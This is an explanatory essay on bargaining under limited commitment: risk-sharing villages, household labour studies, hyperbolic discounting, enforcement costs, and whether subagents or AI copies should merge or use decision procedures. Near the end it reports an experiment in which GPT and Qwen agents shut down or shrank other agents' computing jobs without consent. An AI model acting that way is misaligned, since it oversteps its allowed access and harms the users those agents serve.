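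People who fear risk more find it easier to sustain full sharing, because they have more to lose by being alone. If one of two people can make binding promises, some form of full sharing is always possible, as long as the other gets a large enough share to stay voluntarily. By analogy, a designer who could bind only one of two subagents might not have to bind the other.

### Weights that move only when they must

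Ligon, Thomas and Worrall extended the theory to households whose incomes follow more complicated patterns, and to agreements backed by penalties such as the disapproval of neighbours. Their main result describes how the weights in an agreement change. At any moment, the two households divide their joint income as if they were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. Let λ be the weight on the first household relative to the second. Each set of circumstances, such as a bad harvest for one household and a good one for the other, has an interval of values of λ. The best agreement then follows a simple rule:

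- If last period's λ lies inside the current interval, it stays the same.
- If it lies below the interval, it rises to the bottom of the interval.
- If it lies above the interval, it falls to the top.

Whenever the weight λ changes, one household is indifferent between staying in the agreement and leaving it. The households change λ as little as possible because they share risk best when the weight is constant.

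A household whose weight has risen keeps the higher weight until someone else would otherwise leave. This gives it a reason to help a neighbour today, since it may get a larger share for years in return. The arrangement works partly like an informal loan. Ligon and colleagues find that agreements in which the weight returns to its original value whenever possible allow much less risk sharing.

The terms of the pizza deal can also depend on past events in this way. Suppose δ is 0.9 and David has agreed that John may refuse anchovy three times in ten. If the odds then return to even, John gains about 0.65 a round under this agreement and David 0.20. David would prefer the old terms, but he still does better by staying in the deal than by leaving, so John can keep the concession.

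If the parties are patient enough, the intervals for all circumstances overlap, and λ eventually settles at a value inside every interval and stays there. From then on the parties choose as one agent with a fixed utility function would, though either can still leave. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, proves a matching result for two people in similar positions, for whom imperfect risk sharing is optimal in the long run exactly when they aren't patient enough.

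Subagents can end up acting like a merged agent without a binding merger, but they must be patient, and their circumstances must stay within the range they have already adapted to. A new opportunity for one of them could change the weights again. Powell's condition covers the more extreme case in which no credible change of terms will keep both parties in the agreement.

Anything that makes it easier for a member to manage alone can weaken the agreement. Ligon and colleagues note that households may end up worse off if they gain a way to store income from one period to the next. Storage is useful in itself, but it also makes leaving the agreement less risky, so the households can sustain less sharing. It can help instead if it lets a household put up something valuable as a bond. Similarly, a subagent that got better at pursuing its goals without the others could leave the whole agent worse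 off.

### Weights that both parties want to move

Parties who can bind themselves completely will still agree to changing weights if they have different beliefs, as Alice and Bob did with their cake-dividing robot, so changing weights don't always mean that commitment is weak. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out how far the weights should move.

The robot multiplies each player's starting weight by the probability that player assigned to what the robot has seen. Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice assigned a probability of 0.9 to the cake being red, while Bob assigned 0.1. If the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. The robot gives Alice the whole cake whenever her weight is above two thirds, so she gets it all. If Bob then wins a second bet at the same odds, their weights are equal again. Players with the same beliefs assign the same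 probabilities, so their relative weights never change and the robot maximises a fixed weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi described.

Both players welcome these shifts in advance because each expects to win. Under limited commitment, the weights instead move towards whoever has the better alternative to staying. The parties accept this only because they can't promise to stay, and they could both expect to do better if they could make that promise. So an observer who sees an agent's priorities drift needs to know what triggered the drift before concluding that its parts failed to commit.

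The two theories also conflict when a player keeps losing. After three wrong guesses in a row at these odds, Bob's weight is about one in 730, and he would prefer any alternative that gave him even a little cake. Critch points out that the theorem doesn't account for what each player could get without an agreement. Subagents that disagree about the world but remain free to leave would probably have to make smaller bets, so that the loser always kept enough weight to stay.

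### Evidence from villages and marriages

In farming villages without formal insurance, neighbours often help each other through bad years, though no court enforces the arrangement. If they insured each other fully, a household's consumption would depend on the village's total income and not on its own. Robert Townsend found that this was roughly true in Indian villages, but a household's own income still mattered. Ligon and colleagues used data from three of those villages to test whether limited commitment could explain why it did.

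Researchers estimated how each household's income varied in three villages, worked out the best agreement that nobody would leave, and compared its predictions with what people actually consumed. In all three villages, the model did better than full insurance and better than a version of the model without memory. It could fully explain how consumption responded to changes in income. It was less successful at explaining differences in households' average consumption, because wealthier households consumed less than it predicted.

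Married couples are closer to a single agent, since they usually share a home and a budget. Economists long treated a household as one decision-maker with one utility function. More recently, they have studied whether spouses keep to the division of influence they settled on at the start. The three standard possibilities differ in whether unexpected wage changes affect each spouse's weight in joint decisions.

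| | Change in wages now | Change in wages in the past |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | No effect | No effect |
| No commitment | Shifts the weights | No effect |
| Limited commitment | Can shift the weights | Can still affect the weights |

*Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labour Supply* (Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues, 2025) looks for these effects in how much people work. If a woman's wage rises unexpectedly, she would do better on her own than before, so she may gain influence in the marriage. More influence should mean more leisure for her and more work for her husband. A wage rise also changes behaviour in other ways, for instance by making the family richer, so the researchers control for income, wealth, consumption and the partner's earnings. Any remaining effect of past wages should be due to bargaining.

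The data come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey, for 1999 to 2019. The main test uses 8,513 observations of married couples in which both spouses worked. People whose wages rose unexpectedly in one survey tended to work shorter hours in the next, two years later. Husbands also worked more if their wives' wages had risen. Theloudis and colleagues reject both full commitment and no commitment.

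However, past wages had only a small effect on bargaining. A 10% rise in a man's wage went with a rise of about 0.12% in his bargaining weight two years later. For women the estimate was 0.09%, which was not clearly different from zero. The estimated carryover of a change in weight from one survey to the next was only about 0.015. If weights stayed fixed until someone was ready to leave, one might expect a figure much closer to 1. Errors in measuring wages and hours push such estimates towards zero, which may partly explain the low figure. Even so, these couples seem closer to constant renegotiation than the formal result suggests. They also varied a great deal, and many showed no bargaining effects.

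That test could rule out the two extremes but could not formally reject limited commitment itself. Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, made this possible by testing the direction of the effects. Under limited commitment, a past wage rise should make the person who received it work less now. If it made them work more, past events would matter, but not in the way limited commitment predicts.

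The test was applied to 39,804 households in 15 European countries, using surveys from 2005 to 2019. It rejected both full commitment and the usual version of no commitment in 11 countries, though in a few of these only at the looser 10% significance level. It rejected neither in Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the United Kingdom. It didn't reject limited commitment at the 5% level in any country, and only Greece came close.

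In most of the countries that fit the theory, a 10% change in last year's wage changed a person's hours by up to 1% through bargaining alone. In Italy and Luxembourg, the effect was up to three times as large. For comparison, the ordinary response to a higher wage is typically 5% or more.

In the four countries where no theory could be rejected, the test was probably too weak. When Chiappori and colleagues also required the effects of current wages to have the right direction, they could reject the no-commitment model at the 10% level in only nine countries. The evidence for limited commitment therefore comes mostly from countries such as Austria, Italy and Luxembourg, where people's own past wages had clear effects in the predicted direction.

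### What couples can tell us about parts of a mind

In these tests, a fully committed couple looks exactly like a household with one utility function. The results are therefore evidence that two people can stay together and share a home and a budget for years without merging into one utility function. An outsider who watched them for a few weeks might take them for a single sensible decision-maker, because the bargaining shows only when one spouse's prospects change.

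It is less clear how much of this applies to subagents. A spouse can move out, and their wage is a fair guide to how well they would live afterwards. The part of a person that wants sleep can't leave, so its alternative to cooperating is to obstruct the other parts, and there is no survey data on how well that works. Spouses may also stay together for their children or because divorce is expensive, and subagents might have weaker or stronger ties than these.

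The samples also leave out agreements that failed. They include only couples who stayed together for at least three surveys and in which both partners worked, so they can't be used to estimate how often such agreements collapse.

The method may be more useful for studying subagents than the estimates are. Suppose one part of an agent could easily get its way alone for a month, and then conditions went back to normal. If the agent had a fixed utility function, its priorities should be the same after that month as before it. If its parts were bargaining under limited commitment, the favoured part might keep some of the influence it gained. It would be hard to rule out that the agent had simply learned something during the month.

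### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has applied bargaining to the human mind. In his account, the parties are mostly the same person at different times. They come into conflict because people discount delayed rewards along a hyperbola, so a reward's value is roughly its size divided by the delay. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, which makes small rewards very tempting when they are close.

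Suppose a reward of size *R* that comes after *D* days is worth *R*/(1 + *D*) now. A student can stay in bed this morning for an immediate reward of 6, or get up and write for a reward of 10 tomorrow. This morning, writing is worth only 5, so the student stays in bed. Five days earlier, the same student would have valued staying in bed at 1 and writing at 1.43, and would have planned to write. An agent that discounted rewards by a constant factor each day would never reverse its preference merely because time had passed.

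The student's successive selves are in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each morning's self wants the later ones to get up and write, but would rather stay in bed itself. It can't make a deal with them, because they don't exist yet. But it can treat its own choice as a test case for theirs. If it stays in bed today, it has reason to expect that later selves will too, so it stands to lose much more than one morning's work.

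A student who sees the choice this way compares four mornings in bed, worth 6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 12.5 today, with four mornings of writing, worth 5 + 3.33 + 2.5 + 2 = 12.83. The student therefore gets up, but would stay in bed if choosing only for today. With a constant discount factor, bundling the mornings would make no difference, because each extra morning would favour the same option as the first.

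Ainslie uses this to explain willpower without a separate faculty that overrules temptation. People keep the agreement because of their own predictions about what they will do later. Those predictions have to depend strongly on today's choice. If the student looks a week ahead, getting up is worthwhile only if staying in bed today would lower the chance of writing on each of the next six days by about 38 percentage points. A student who is sure to write tomorrow, or sure not to, regardless of today's choice might as well sleep in.

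Treating every lapse as a precedent can also make people rigid. They may be afraid to take a day off even when rest would help their work. The bargain then protects the long-term interest at the expense of what the person as a whole would want. John and David can adjust their terms when the odds change, but a person who bends a rule for good reasons may find it hard to tell whether the rule still holds.

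It is difficult to test whether people link their choices in this way. Schuhr designed an experiment on whether people bundle sequences of expected rewards in *Regulation of Choice Behavior*, a doctoral thesis in economics at the University of Cape Town. Such an experiment has to rule out other reasons for waiting. People may discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so they may wait for a bundle because it is bigger. They may also like deciding for several weeks at once because it commits them in advance, which makes a bargain between selves unnecessary. Ainslie's account also requires people to bundle choices themselves, by believing that today's choice will be repeated. An experiment that has them make all the choices together doesn't show that they can do this.

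A critic might also object that today's self can't bind tomorrow's self, only learn what it is likely to do. This objection is weaker here than for two copies of a language model playing a single round, because tomorrow's self will remember what happened today. Someone who has got up early for a month has evidence that they can do it, and may try harder as a result.

### Keeping old promises

Ngo's *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and bargain with each other as the agent grows more capable. This account depends on the subagents being able to make binding agreements, and Ngo asks what would hold them to those agreements when nobody outside enforces them.

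A later version of the agent may be under great pressure to break promises an earlier version made, especially if the earlier version was badly mistaken. For example, a medieval believer might have promised to put the fate of their soul above everything else, and later come to think that there are no souls. The earlier version also usually can't predict what a much cleverer successor will do. That rules out one familiar reason for keeping promises, that the other party would not have dealt with you if it had foreseen that you would cheat.

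Ngo's tentative answer is an argument from symmetry. If an agent breaks the promises of its past self, nothing obvious stops its future self from breaking the promises it makes now. Every version of the agent gains if its successors are loyal to it, so keeping promises might become a Schelling point, a solution that parties settle on without discussion because each expects the others to choose it. Keeping old promises may also get easier as the agent grows. An agent with a hundred times the resources of its earlier self can often give that self what it wanted using only a small share of what it has.

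Ngo calls all this speculative, and the argument has a gap. John and David's deal is strongest where David can punish John in the next round for cheating, but a past self can't punish anyone. The present self loses by cheating only if its successors take the breach as a precedent, which is the same link that Ainslie's student relies on. A clever successor could weaken that link by keeping sensible promises and dropping foolish ones. It might expect its own promises to survive because it considers them sensible, but its successor could apply the same test more strictly and drop them.

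A norm against breaking any promise would close that loophole, but it would leave the former believer serving a soul that doesn't exist. The rule from limited commitment suggests a compromise in which old terms stand until some part of the agent would do better by abandoning them, and then change only enough to keep that part in. An early goal could then keep more influence than it would win if bargaining started over. But the other subagents would still have to lose something by ignoring the subagent with that goal, or it would have no way to hold them to the bargain.

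## What enforcement costs

To enforce a bargain, a subagent has to notice when another breaks it and then respond. This can take more effort than the bargain is worth.

### One-off and recurring costs

The parties to an internal contract have to bargain over the terms, check that everyone keeps to them, punish anyone who doesn't, and maintain whatever does the checking and punishing. Bargaining mostly takes effort once, but the parties have to bargain again whenever circumstances change and someone asks for new terms. Checking and maintenance use resources for as long as the contract lasts. If the threat of punishment works, nobody has to carry it out, but the parties still lose something when a faulty check leads them to punish someone innocent.

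In the two-trade pizza deal, John and David each gain 0.5 a round, or 1 between them. Enforcement pays only if it costs less than that. A one-off cost has to be spread over the life of the deal. If the pair pay F to set up the contract and *c* in every round, including the present one, the deal is worth having when

(1 − δ)F + *c* < 1.

If F is 4, *c* is 0.3 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, the left side is 0.7, so the subagents should go ahead. If δ is 0.5, the left side is 2.3, and they should keep their vetoes.

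Enforcement can leave the pair better off overall but one man worse off. If it costs 0.8 a round and David bears 0.6 of that, the pair gain 0.2, but David loses 0.1 and refuses. Unless John can compensate him, each man's share of the cost has to be below 0.5. Checking each share separately is also safer because the two men's gains can only be added if they have a common unit.

The same rule covers the objection that subagents may dislike the dealmaking itself. If John hates haggling, he suffers once. At δ = 0.9 the deal is worth 5 to him, ten times his gain per round, so his dislike of haggling would have to be at least that large to stop him. If he hates being watched or having lots drawn over his dinner, he suffers in every round, and a dislike worth 0.5 per round is enough to stop him. But a large enough dislike can explain any refusal, so anyone who relies on this objection ought to have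 other evidence of the dislike, such as John avoiding negotiations that have nothing to do with pizza.

### How often to check

If John openly vetoes a trade, David doesn't need to investigate. Checks matter when a breach could be mistaken for bad luck. For example, the part of a person that wants sleep might make the person drowsy at nine in the evening. Suppose John can wreck an anchovy trade and blame the seller, and David can do the same with a pepperoni trade. Suppose also that each can find out what happened only by spending resources on a check.

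A man who breaks his promise gains 1. If the other man checks with probability *a* and a cheat who is caught loses P, cheating brings no expected gain when *a* × P is at least 1. One of the two men must make a sacrifice each round, so there is one promise to check per round. If each check lowers their combined payoff by *m*, checking at the lowest sufficient rate, 1/P, lowers it by an average of *m*/P a round, so doubling the penalty halves the loss. With a penalty of 4, for example, they need to check one time in four, and if each check lowers their payoff by 0.4, they lose an average of 0.1 a round.

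If nobody outside the deal can impose a penalty, the worst either man can do to a cheat is end the deal. The cheat then loses future gains worth 0.5δ/(1 − δ) today. The last column of the table adds a bond worth 2, a deposit that the cheat also loses.

| δ | What a cheat loses if the deal ends | Checks needed without a bond | Checks needed with a bond of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 22% of the time | 15% |
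| 0.8 | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.67 | 1 | Always | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No rate works | 40% |

Checking slightly too rarely is worse than not checking at all. At δ = 0.9, a 20% chance of losing 4.5 is an expected loss of 0.9, which is too small to deter a purely selfish John. He cheats every time, and the pair have also used resources on the checks.

Checks also reduce the value of the deal, which weakens the threat to end it. Suppose δ is 0.9 and John and David split the loss in payoff from each check. If that loss totals 0.5, they have to check about 25% of the time instead of 22%. If it totals more than about 1.13, no rate works, because checking often enough to limit breaches would leave the deal hardly worth keeping.

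Parties may respond by promising only what they can easily check. Dai suggested that academics focus on publishing papers because universities can easily enforce an agreement to reward publication, but not one to reward work on the most important problems. A person writing a thesis can make a similar internal bargain to write 500 words a day, which is easy to verify, but the part that would rather sleep can meet the target with bad writing.

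### Who holds the bond

At δ = 0.5, John and David need a bond. One worth 0.5 would be just enough if they checked every time. But an impatient man who must wait years to get back a deposit that earns nothing loses little by forfeiting it, so the figures in the table assume that the deposit earns interest or keeps benefiting its owner in the meantime.

If John holds David's bond, he can gain by accusing David falsely, but if David holds it himself, he can refuse to give it up. Two companies would have a bank hold the bond and rely on the courts to keep the bank honest, but an agent with two subagents has no third part to hold it.

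Adding a third party to hold the bonds doesn't necessarily help. A selfish holder will take them unless its future fees are worth more. Suppose the holder is as impatient as John and David, at δ = 0.5, and holds a bond of 0.5 from each. It can take 1 now, while the future payments from a fee of *f* a round are worth only *f*, so it stays honest only if the fee is at least 1 a round. That fee would use up the whole gain from the deal, even before anyone pays for a check. Impatient parties, who most need a bond, are therefore the least able to hire a holder from among themselves. They need a holder who is more patient or is supervised by an outsider.

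A person can ask someone else to enforce a commitment. For example, they could give a friend $500 to donate if a thesis chapter is late. But that also penalizes the part of the person that wanted to write. A better bond would be something that only the tempted part values, such as a week of late mornings that the person gets only when the chapter is done. Similarly, the designer of an AI system might withhold computing time that one subagent wants for its own tasks, if the designer can tell which subagent was at fault.

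An enforcer is more likely to be worthwhile when many parties share it. If it takes 3 a round, John and David would lose by using it, because they gain only 1 a round between them. Ten such pairs gain 10 a round and would keep 7 if they shared it. An agent with many subagents may therefore find an enforcer worthwhile when an agent with two doesn't, although having more subagents also means more of them might hold out for better terms.

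### What commitment was worth in a laboratory

Acemoglu's ruler and citizens could not reach a deal because neither side could make a binding promise. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, tested a simplified version of this problem on 160 students at an Argentine university. The students played in pairs, one as ruler and one as citizen. The citizen chose an effort level between 0 and 1, which produced income of 0.5 plus twice the effort. Free time was worth up to 0.5 to the citizen. Full effort therefore gave the pair a total of 2.5, all of it income, while no effort gave them 1, half from income and half from free time.

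The citizen began by promising to pay the ruler for giving up the power to tax. A ruler who kept the power instead promised to tax a specific amount. The researchers varied how likely these promises were to be binding. Each student played four paid rounds under one set of rules and never met the same partner twice in a row.

| Promises that bind | Predicted total | Actual total | Times the ruler gave up power, out of 80 |
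|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.51 | 8 |
| The ruler's, 25% of the time | 1.875 | 1.53 | 3 |
| The ruler's, 75% of the time | 2.5 | 1.96 | 2 |
| The citizen's, always | 2.5 | 2.01 | 41 |

Only the large improvements in commitment raised the total significantly. A point was worth $5.18, so a 75% chance of enforcement was worth about $2.30 a round to a pair, while a 25% chance was worth about nine cents. The experimenters provided enforcement free, but if the students had had to buy it, a cheap and weak enforcer would probably have been a bad purchase. Similarly, only a high deposit worked in an escrow experiment by Juergen Bracht and Nick Feltovich, which Galiani and colleagues describe.

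The pizza calculation also has a threshold, but that one follows from the theory. In the experiment, the theory predicted that weak enforcement would raise the total by 0.875, but the total rose by only 0.02. Part of the reason is that students cooperated more than selfish players would when no promise was binding, which left less to gain from enforcement. Citizens worked although the ruler could take everything, and when rulers had given up power, citizens voluntarily paid them 0.59 on average. Galiani and colleagues attribute this to altruism or a wish to reward trust. A subagent that cares only about pepperoni would have neither motive, so the theory may fit subagents better than it fits students. The experiment tested only one weak and one strong level of enforcement for the ruler's promises, so it doesn't show how strong enforcement must be to be worthwhile.

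The last row of the table is the most instructive for a merger, because the citizen's promise was certain to bind there and the ruler still kept power almost half the time. The pair earned nearly the full 2.5 when the ruler gave up power, but only 1.51 when the ruler kept it. The rulers' choice depended on the citizens' offers, which averaged 1.19 in the deals rulers accepted and 0.74 in the ones they refused. Rulers who kept power earned 1.02. Most of the loss that remained under perfect enforcement therefore came from failed bargaining.

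### Paying once or paying for ever

Dai argues that AIs would rather merge than trade because trading partners have to keep enforcing their contracts, while AIs that build a joint successor have to verify it only once.

If contracts cost John and David 0.2 a round, a merger with the same benefits is better at δ = 0.9 if verifying it costs less than 2. At δ = 0.5 the limit falls to 0.4, so patience seems to favour merging.

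For the cost of checks, however, patience makes surprisingly little difference. Patient parties have more future rounds to check, but they also lose more if the deal ends, so they can check less often. In the pizza deal these effects nearly cancel. Discounted to today, all the checks the pair will ever make cost about 2*m*/δ, or 2.2 times the price of a single check when δ is 0.9. Verifying a whole new agent surely costs more than twice as much as finding out who spoiled one pizza trade. (This ignores the way that expensive checks weaken the threat.)

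If John and David only face these two kinds of trade, they should probably keep a contract and check it now and then. Dai's argument is stronger when the parties' dealings are so varied that they would have to renegotiate constantly, when they miss many deals because each hides what it knows, or when ending the relationship is a weak threat. However, a party that verifies a merger only once has one chance to catch a mistake, while a contract gives it a new chance every round.

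### Agents that want the same thing

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) considered a company whose workers are all AIs that share the chief executive's goals. Among people, coordination costs grow faster than the number of people, which limits how large companies get. Dai expected the AI company to avoid nearly all the costs that come from differences in values, including monitoring, auditing, costly signalling and trades lost because one side knows more than the other. Looking only at efficiency, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy.

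The economist Robin Hanson had already objected to this idea, arguing that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Dai found this puzzling and asked what other factors Hanson had in mind, but got no answer. Hanson's blog post *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* suggests some. It quotes a list of four handicaps of large firms, drawn from the work of the economist Oliver Williamson. Two of them, weak accountability at the top and limits on what a firm can pay for good performance, come largely from conflicting interests. The other two would remain even if everyone wanted the same thing, because employees would still struggle to understand what a large firm is trying to do, and information would still have to pass through many layers of managers.

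*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* makes a similar case about society at large. People who make doilies know that somebody wants to buy one, but they have trouble finding that person. But a reader who had worked in large companies, and had first told Dai that the trouble there was a plan too complicated for anyone to follow, later came to think that conflicts of interest matter more. Dai added that a company of like-minded workers could run its divisions almost as separate firms, with someone at the top looking for the rare cases where they should act together.

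Recent experiments with language models support Hanson. In a game that Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave to pairs of models, both players receive the same reward, so they have no conflict at all. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob has to name the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off as a free signal, or pay 5 to remove the wall so that Bob can see for himself. The light would be perfect if they had agreed what it meant, but they haven't. If Bob is equally likely to read it either way, a guess is worth nothing on average, while removing the wall guarantees them 5. (Either player can also end the game for a small reward.)

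Many of the models used the light anyway. In one failed round, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, decided that a light most naturally meant a cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided it meant a dog. Being copies of the same model didn't reliably help. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time when it knew nothing about its partner, but only about 5% of the time when told its partner was an identical copy. It seems to have expected a copy to find the same signal natural, though its own readings weren't consistent. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of nine such games. Newer models haven't uniformly improved, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

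When Hayler and colleagues gave the models a shared statement of general principles for coordinating, the models consistently took the safe 5. Such a statement only has to be written once, and it needs no enforcer, because a player who shares the other's goal has nothing to gain by ignoring it. Hanson's problem therefore takes less effort to solve than John and David's, at least when the parties can talk beforehand. The rules of this game prevented that, but parts of one mind can usually do it. A merged agent would still have to do this work, so verifying its utility function isn't the only work required.

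### Whether AI makes contracts cheaper

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, argues that AI is "collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating with them and enforcing agreements. If so, contracts over very small gains could become worthwhile. A lawyer would cost too much to protect a gain of half a unit of pizza a round, but a program might do it for almost nothing. However, the thesis sets out a vision for a research programme, and in experiments so far, agents have bargained at low cost but often badly.

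In *CooperBench* (2026), coding agents that worked together did much worse than a single agent given the same total work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't.

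Talking was valuable there, but it isn't always. In a simulated clinic where agents booked urgent appointments for patients, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them. The agents without direct messages could still read shared notes. In more than half of the messaging team's failures on cases where the facts were spread over several calls, the agent in charge had all the facts but still didn't book the patient in.

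Staying divided does not seem to fully explain these gaps, because two small changes closed much or all of them without merging the agents or giving them a way to punish each other. In the budget test, Paliskara and colleagues closed much of the gap by adding a team leader with no jobs of its own. Teams of every size did better even when the leader could only give advice, so a good part of their shortfall came from lacking a plan. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

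The researchers tested the leader only with Claude models, which seldom interfered with one another. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, and the leader's advice might not restrain them. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an enforcer that prevented every breach could have lowered the total score while protecting individual users.

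Putting one agent in charge of the rest can also be expensive. In an experiment described in *Why Coase needs Hayek*, having a leading model manage other models cost four times as much as letting them compete for each question, and produced worse results.

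## Ways to stay divided and still capture the gains

Subagents that don't trust each other enough to merge may still be able to stop missing good trades. They could keep their own goals and some of their power, and agree only on how to make decisions. Ngo argued in 2025 that subagents who can't be sure of each other's honesty will prefer this to a merger, and called the approach coalitional agency. If a divided agent can get most of the benefits of a merger this way, its subagents have little reason to merge.

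### What fixed weights leave out

In Ngo's example of two agents who want cake, the merged agent gives it all to whichever has more weight, and if the weights are equal it doesn't care who gets it. If the two agents have ten cakes to share and value every extra cake as much as the last, no weights make the merged agent aim for five each, because neither agent values fairness and the merged agent has no values except theirs.

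Some of Ngo's readers thought that Alice and Bob had no reason to object, because someone who values every cake equally should be as happy with an even chance of ten cakes as with five for certain. If the merged agent serves whoever turns out to be cheaper to supply, both gain on average, provided that each is equally likely to be that person. If they can tell beforehand who is likely to be cheaper, they can negotiate different weights to compensate.

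Another reply was that real preferences are usually curved, so each extra cake matters less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights give Alice and Bob five each, and raising Alice's weight to 51% shifts only a fifth of a cake to her. Even if a cake for Alice takes half as much effort as a cake for Bob, Bob still gets about 3.3 cakes.

Both replies assume that Alice and Bob know each other's utility functions. Ngo answered that the approach fails once the bargaining is even slightly less ideal. In the curved case, for example, if Bob convinces Alice that cake gives him twice as much utility as it really does, the merged agent gives him eight of the ten cakes. They could agree to ignore the overall size of each other's utilities, but Bob could then claim that fewer than nine cakes are useless to him, and get nine. Ngo points out that, in general,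 the only way to learn another agent's utilities is to ask, and the other agent can lie.

Alice and Bob also can't foresee every choice the merged agent will face, and after merging, neither can object to a choice they didn't expect. Nobody could write a plan for every possible situation, so Ngo suggests that they bargain over a method for making decisions, which can cover problems they haven't thought of. The researcher Scott Garrabrant goes further and rejects the independence axiom, the part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that rules out preferring a coin toss to both of its prizes. On this view, a rational agent may keep to a fair division because its parts once agreed on it.

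### Procedures in place of a merger

Ngo wants subagents to look for incentive-compatible procedures, which are decision rules that each party does best by following honestly. We can use the two-trade pizza deal to compare some of the simplest ones.

| How John and David decide | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|
| Each can veto any trade | 1.5 | 2 |
| A coin toss picks who decides each round | 1.75 | 2.25 |
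| David decides on anchovy offers and John on pepperoni offers | 2 | 2.5 |
| They merge with equal weights | 2 | 2.5 |

Giving each man his own area of control works as well here as a merger. Neither has to report his tastes, so neither can gain by lying about them. This is another form of the original deal, since John gives David control of anchovy offers by lifting his own veto over them. Both men keep their other powers. Someone who wants to cheat will instead argue about the boundary between the two areas. If a seller offers a pizza that is half anchovy and half pepperoni, both men will claim the decision.

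Separate control is wasteful when decisions affect both parties. John would accept a pepperoni offer that raised his utility by 0.1 even if it lowered David's by 3, and David would accept an anchovy offer that did the same to John. Both would be better off over time if each passed up such trades. Separate control can also leave decisions uncoordinated, for example when one spouse books a holiday for the week the builders are coming.

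Tossing a coin to pick who decides captures half the gain. The winner does what he likes, so he has no reason to lie, but he ignores what the other wants. The method works worse for long projects. If a coin toss keeps deciding whether the part of a person that wants to write or the part that wants to rest is in charge, the person may start many chapters and finish none.

For disagreements about values, Ngo favours a version of this that Newberry and Ord proposed for weighing moral views. Each member of an internal parliament votes for a favourite option, and one ballot is drawn at random to decide the outcome. Members with different favourites can also agree to vote for a compromise, and Ngo expects repeated deals like this to build larger and larger coalitions.

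But members who can make deals can also make threats. If sausage isn't available, John names pepperoni and David names anchovy, so on average John gets 2 and David 2.5. Suppose David says he will name plain cheese, which both dislike, unless John votes with him for a pizza that is 70% anchovy and 30% pepperoni. That pizza is worth 1.6 to John and 2.7 to David, if each values a topping in proportion to its area. John would normally refuse it, but if David carried out the threat, John would get only 1.5, so he gives in. The threat works only if John believes it, and he might not, because carrying it out would leave David with 1 instead of 2.5.

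Ordinary majority voting gives two subagents nothing new, because each can still block the other. With three subagents and two options, nobody gains by voting against their own preference, but a majority may impose a large loss on the third subagent for a tiny gain of its own. With more options, a subagent can sometimes get a better result by voting dishonestly. Suppose Carol joins the committee and likes mushroom best, then anchovy, then pepperoni. The three vote between mushroom and anchovy, and then between the winner and pepperoni. If everyone votes honestly, mushroom wins the first vote and then loses to pepperoni, Carol's last choice. If she votes for anchovy in the first vote instead, anchovy wins both votes.

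Carol could instead choose whether John or David decides. She would do best to choose the one whose decisions she liked more. But both men would gain by pretending to share her tastes until she had chosen, and the one she didn't choose would have no say.

In Ngo's best-known example, one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. Alice can guarantee herself half by cutting two pieces she values equally, and Bob gets at least half by his own standards because he picks. But they may miss a better split. Suppose half the cake is chocolate, worth 8 to Alice and 2 to Bob, and the other half is vanilla, worth 2 to Alice and 8 to Bob. If Alice splits both flavours evenly between the pieces, each person gets 5, but each would get 8 if she took the chocolate and he took the vanilla.

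Cutting and choosing can reward deception too. If Alice knows Bob's tastes, she can make one piece from just over five eighths of the vanilla. Bob will choose it because it is worth slightly more than 5 to him, and Alice keeps nearly 8.75. So Bob has a reason to hide his tastes. If Alice thinks he likes the same things she does, she might put five eighths of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob then takes the larger piece, worth 8.75 to him, and leaves her with 5. Each person can still secure half the total value by their own measure, but the procedure isn't strictly incentive-compatible.

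Complicated plans are a problem for most of these methods, because a plan may fail if different subagents control different steps. Ngo would have subagents bid for the right to carry out a whole plan and collect the reward. Suppose one subagent expects a reward of 6 from its plan and another expects 5 from its own. If the agent follows the plan with the highest claimed reward, the second subagent will claim 7. If the winner has to pay its bid, the second subagent would pay 7 for a reward of 5 and lose 2. Bidders may still offer less than they expect to earn, so the better plan sometimes loses. They also need something to pay with, which is awkward for subagents that own nothing separately.

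Ngo would use an internal betting market for predictions, because it eventually becomes clear who was right. The resulting agent might look less like a committee than one would expect, because its market prices would serve as its beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals. Ngo conjectures that utility maximisers bargaining over how to make decisions would often end up with something like this, but grants that such procedures are hard to design.

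All of these methods still work only if the subagents keep to them. When the coin lets David decide on an anchovy offer, John loses 1 by standing aside, just as he did under the original deal. The coin toss is harder to sustain through repetition than the full deal, because a procedure that captures less of the gain gives the parties less to lose by breaking it. John gains only 0.25 a round from the coin toss, so by the earlier reasoning he stands aside only if δ is at least 0.8, compared with two thirds for the full deal.

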